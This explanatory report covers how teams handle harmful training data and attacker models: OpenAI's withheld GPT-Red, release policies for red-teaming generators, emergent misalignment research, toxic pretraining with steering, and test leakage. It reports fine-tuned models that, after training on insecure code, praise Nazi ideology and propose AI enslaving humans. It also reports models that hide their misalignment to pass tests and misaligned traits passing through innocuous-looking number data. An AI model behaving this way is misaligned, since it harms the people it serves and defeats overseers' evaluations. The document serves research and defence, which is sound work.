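A model that generates effective attacks for training can also be used to attack real systems. OpenAI's GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, including models already in public use, and OpenAI keeps it internal. In its web post on GPT-Red, the company says that separating the model from its products keeps the malicious skills away from attackers while still making the products more resistant to attacks. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, the reporter Constantin (2026) wrote that the company considers the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it, but this is the reporter's wording and is stronger than what OpenAI's post says.

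Attackers could use such a model faster than developers could defend against it, which is a good reason to withhold it. An attacker could use a leaked copy the same day, but OpenAI's remedy was to train a new model, and businesses may keep running older models for months afterwards.

OpenAI has been more open about methods and individual attacks. In 2024, it published a research paper describing how it trained an earlier automated attacker. Its post on GPT-Red includes an attack that worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.6. The company also disclosed the weaknesses that GPT-Red found in the office vending machine, and says new safeguards are being tested.

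### Teams that publish

Academic teams usually release more. Zhang and colleagues offer PersonaHate's code, the selected personas and a representative subset of the training data under responsible-use terms, but say they will not provide an unrestricted interface for generating hate. They argue that their pipeline adds no new ability to write hate speech because its models were already public, though they accept that combining the steps may add some risk. The added risk is probably small, since anyone with about $120 and some GPU time could produce a similar collection.

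Fang and colleagues publish the method of Reverse Constitutional AI but restrict access to the toxic data, so that other researchers can examine the method but not reuse the text. The restriction mostly prevents casual reuse, because the paper describes its prompts and training settings in enough detail that a capable reader with an open model could probably make similar data.

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA acknowledge that red-teaming methods can help attackers, but think that access to such tools helps developers more. They turned a small, safety-trained open model into an attacker model. This slightly weakens the case for secrecy, because withholding one attacker model does not stop other people from building their own.

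Openness most clearly benefits replication. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used four harmful datasets built by earlier teams to test a popular explanation of why some models misbehave after harmful training, and found that it failed on some of them. They then published their own code, data and misbehaving models. Small groups also need shared attacks to defend their models. A university can't afford a training run on the scale of GPT-Red's, so it would otherwise have to test its models against weaker attacks.

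The argument against releasing generators and their output openly is that nobody can take them back afterwards. Responsible-use terms restrain only people who intend to follow them, and a generator that accepts any goal in plain language is most useful to attackers with little skill. A published hate speech dataset also shows attackers what detectors trained on it will learn, which helps them write abuse that those detectors miss.

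A team should therefore ask how much a release would add to what attackers already have. Releasing PersonaHate looks reasonable because open models already write hate speech readily, so the dataset adds little. Few attackers could pay to train GPT-Red, so releasing it would help them a lot, and the decision to withhold it also looks reasonable.

### Harmful training that spreads

Harmful data can change a model in ways unrelated to the data's subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

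It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazi ideology, and others proposed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of questions they selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary conversations, because the questions were hand-picked.

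Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. The researchers trained models on:

- secure code
- data that taught the model to stop refusing harmful requests
- the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class

None of these models became misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues think the model learns from the intent that the answers seem to imply. Giving someone flawed code looks malicious if they asked for normal code, but not if they are a teacher who requested it. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 version of the work by Betley et al., had already reported that adding a benign motive to the insecure data prevented the effect.

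The second comparison is reassuring for anyone building a generator, because it suggests that removing a model's refusals need not make it hostile in general. However, the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a team that checks a fine-tuned model only for refusals could miss the problem completely.

The risk of training a model on harmful text depends on what the model learns to write. A classifier that reads insults and outputs a score is unlikely to become a hostile assistant, and a target model trained on attacks learns to write refusals. The risk is greatest for a model that learns to write harmful answers itself, such as a generator fine-tuned on bad advice.

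### Remedies and their limits

Stopping training early doesn't look promising. Betley and colleagues tested an open coding model every ten steps and found no simple stopping point at which it had learned the task without the wider misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules, but none gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects when the model had learned the narrow task equally well.

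The spread is at least partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used the model's internal activations from before the harmful training to measure the cosine distance from each of 822 test prompts to the average of the harmful training prompts. After the training, prompts nearer the training data drew worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For models without the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07. The researchers grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer, so the prediction for any single prompt is probably much less accurate.

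A dataset's format matters as well as its subject. When the researchers rewrote datasets in another format, for example by turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. But the misbehaviour may only have become harder to find. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed fine when asked in plain English.

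A team could also try to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment and remove it. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different harmful datasets. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model. But for bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased. A team would therefore need to find the direction for its own dataset.

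*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews other remedies for emergent misalignment, such as restricting how much training can change the model. These reduce the misalignment without eliminating it. Some only hide it, so that the model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

EMERGE is a good template for a team's own checks. The benchmark covers 3,202 test items and eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. It compares each model before and after training, and excludes items on the same subject as the training data. It also tracks incoherent answers and loss of ability, which a judge could mistake for malice. Domingues and colleagues applied their benchmark to eight open models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with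 good answers, and those copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

Those near-zero results are compatible with the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, because EMERGE's controls had aligned answers to the same prompts, and a rise in toxicity or compliance is a different fault. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate had quite different profiles on EMERGE, so a generator team that measures only one broad rate could approve a model that has become much more deceptive but no more abusive. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so small differences between profiles may be due to chance.

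Data that looks harmless can still pass on a generator's misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, made misaligned by training on the insecure-code data, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. A team that uses a misaligned generator to write the harmless half of a dataset therefore can't confirm that the text is safe just by reading it.

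### Toxic text in pretraining

Toxic data can also be useful if developers include it early in training and correct the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then used activation steering to reduce the models' toxicity.

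The table compares clean training data with the 10% mixture. Toxicity is Perspective API's rating of answers to ToxiGen prompts, on a scale up to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity | Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 80% |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 | 82% |
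| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 | not tested |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 46% |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 | 38.5% |

Without steering, the toxic data made the model more toxic and no more resistant to attack, but the same data helped when steering was added. The third and fourth rows give the best evidence of this. The model with 10% toxic data needed only weak steering to become less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and it kept more of its general ability.

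The proposed explanation is that a model with little experience of toxic text represents toxicity poorly, along nearly the same direction as some unrelated idea. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from the other idea, compared with 2 units at a similarity of 0.2. Training on more toxic text seems to separate the directions, so the developer can steer harder with the same side effect. Consistent with this, linear probes detected toxicity about one percentage point better after toxic training.

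The fall in attack success from 46% to 38.5% is weaker evidence. The test used 200 harmful requests, so the number of successful attacks fell from 92 to 77. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The strongly steered toxic model also had the worst loss in the table, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer give a useful answer.

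The benefit extended beyond steering to DPO, after which toxicity was 27.5 with the 10% mixture and 38.9 with clean data. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the gain was less than two points. When the mixture exceeded 10%, the advantage under steering began to shrink.

These results are compatible with the work on emergent misalignment because the training differed. In pretraining, the 4chan posts were a small part of a huge mixture, and the developer trained or steered the model afterwards. In narrow fine-tuning, the harmful text was the assistant's own answer to every request, and no correction followed. The posts were also real, so the experiment doesn't show that generated abuse would work as well. It gives developers a reason to test some toxic text in pretraining, but stored harmful answers still need careful handling.

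### Leaks into training data and tests

Stored data can reach the wrong training run by accident. Suppose the gardening forum keeps its preference pairs in a file with one column of polite replies and one of insults. If a script reads the wrong column, the forum's assistant learns to insult its members. A file that loses its labels, or the requests that go with each answer, carries the same risk. The insecure-code experiments suggest that context can determine what a model learns, so a teaching example may become harmful without its explanation.

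Leaks can also happen outside the team. Web crawlers collect public repositories, so text that one team publishes to train a detector can end up in another company's pretraining data. The 4chan results suggest that a little toxic text there may do no lasting harm. A leaked test does more predictable damage, because it makes later models look safer than they are. If 30% of a test's prompts leak, and a model fails on 1% of those and 20% of the others, its measured failure rate is

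0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%

although it would fail on 20% of new prompts. The true effect is hard to measure from outside because most developers don't publish their training data.

Several cheap precautions help:

- Store the label and the purpose inside every record, so that no text can lose them when someone copies it.
- Keep harmful answers in a different place from data approved for training assistants, and make training scripts reject any record marked harmful by default.
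- Put a canary string in every file. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so developers can search for it and drop the file. It protects only against developers who look for it, and a copied extract may not contain it.
- Publish part of a test and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public part, the test has probably leaked.

### Stereotypes and the people who read them

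Generated hate speech repeats stereotypes about the groups it attacks, and a detector trained on it can learn wrong associations from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that labels of *hate* or *not hate* cannot capture every case, such as a slur that members of a group have reclaimed or a quotation in a post that condemns it. If the generator uses slurs only in hateful posts, the detector may flag harmless posts by the people it is meant to protect. The team should generate or collect harmless uses of the same words and ask people from the affected groups to check them.

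PersonaHate's identity labels could also cause harm if someone used them to profile people. Zhang and colleagues restrict the labels to training and evaluating detectors, and they left unnecessary hateful examples out of the paper.

Somebody has to read the text to check it for stereotypes, and this can be distressing. PersonaHate cites research that found an association between exposure to online hate speech and more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers limited their own reading by leaving most of the labelling to models, and the human check of labels covered 400 of 791,283 texts, or about 0.05%. This greatly reduced the reviewers' exposure, but a stereotype that appears in one text in a thousand would probably have been missing from the texts they checked.

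Fang and colleagues describe more thorough protection for the experts who read their toxic data. The reviewers had experience with such material and gave informed consent after a warning about violent content. They were paid, worked in short phases, could skip any text or leave without penalty, and had access to mental health support. The paper doesn't report how the reviewers felt afterwards, so readers can't judge from it how well these measures worked.

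Letting reviewers skip texts is humane, but it can bias the check if they skip the worst ones. A team should record how many texts reviewers skip in each category and report those counts with the error rate. It should not pressure anyone to review the skipped texts.

### Providers' terms and researcher access

A commercial provider's usage policy may forbid requests for hateful or dangerous text, and its terms may limit the use of the model's output to train other models. The model might still comply with a request that the policy forbids, and the provider might then suspend the account.

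PersonaHate used generators including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and trained detectors on their output. Its ethics statement says the models are publicly accessible but doesn't discuss the providers' terms. Public access to a model doesn't imply permission to train on its output. Open models don't require an account, but their licences may also carry conditions.

It can be unclear whether a restriction applies. For example, a provider may forbid using its output to train competing models. A forum's insult detector would hardly compete with the provider's chatbot, but a general safety classifier might compete with its moderation service. A team in doubt should ask the provider in writing and keep the answer with a dated copy of the terms. It should also record which model generated each text, so that it can remove a provider's texts if the terms turn out to forbid their use.

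Some providers may give approved researchers more freedom. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes OpenAI's plan for a trusted partner system, in which only known groups could use its latest models for security work. Such a system lets a provider loosen its safeguards only for defenders. But the provider decides who counts as a defender, and approval for cybersecurity would not necessarily cover hate speech. Applicants should ask for permission that names the kind of text they will generate and what they will train on it.

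### Rules for handling the generator and its output

Fang and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts their method use strict access controls, log every run that optimises for harm, and set conditions that stop a run automatically. They advise against ever connecting such a generator to a public service. The table draws on this advice and the risks above to give teams a starting point for their own rules.

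| Material | Who may use it | What to release |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained to attack, or with its refusals removed | A few named people, on a machine with no public connection | A description and test results; offer to run it on other teams' models |
| Attack prompts that still work | The red team and the affected developer | Private reports first, then selected examples after a fix |
| Generated hate speech | The people who train and check the classifier | A labelled subset, to researchers who accept terms of use |
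| Harmful answers with practical detail | As few people as possible | Counts and redacted summaries only |
| Filters, scoring code and evaluation results | Anyone | Everything, after removing working attacks |

A log should record who ran the generator, when and why, which model and prompt they used, how many texts it produced and where copies went. It should refer to harmful texts by number instead of repeating them, so that the log doesn't become another copy to protect. A second person should approve any new category of harm before the first run.

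Teams should also delete generated texts they don't need. PersonaHate's training set uses about 8.5% of the valid texts its generators wrote. Keeping the rest would mean protecting more than 700,000 texts that add nothing to the classifier. A team can keep a small sample of the rejected texts to check its filters, and delete the others once it has finished testing.

The gardening forum needs only a light version of these rules. Two moderators could run an open model on one computer, log each batch, and store the insults separately from the data for the writing assistant. They could publish the filtering code and the classifier's error rates, and share the insults with another forum on request.
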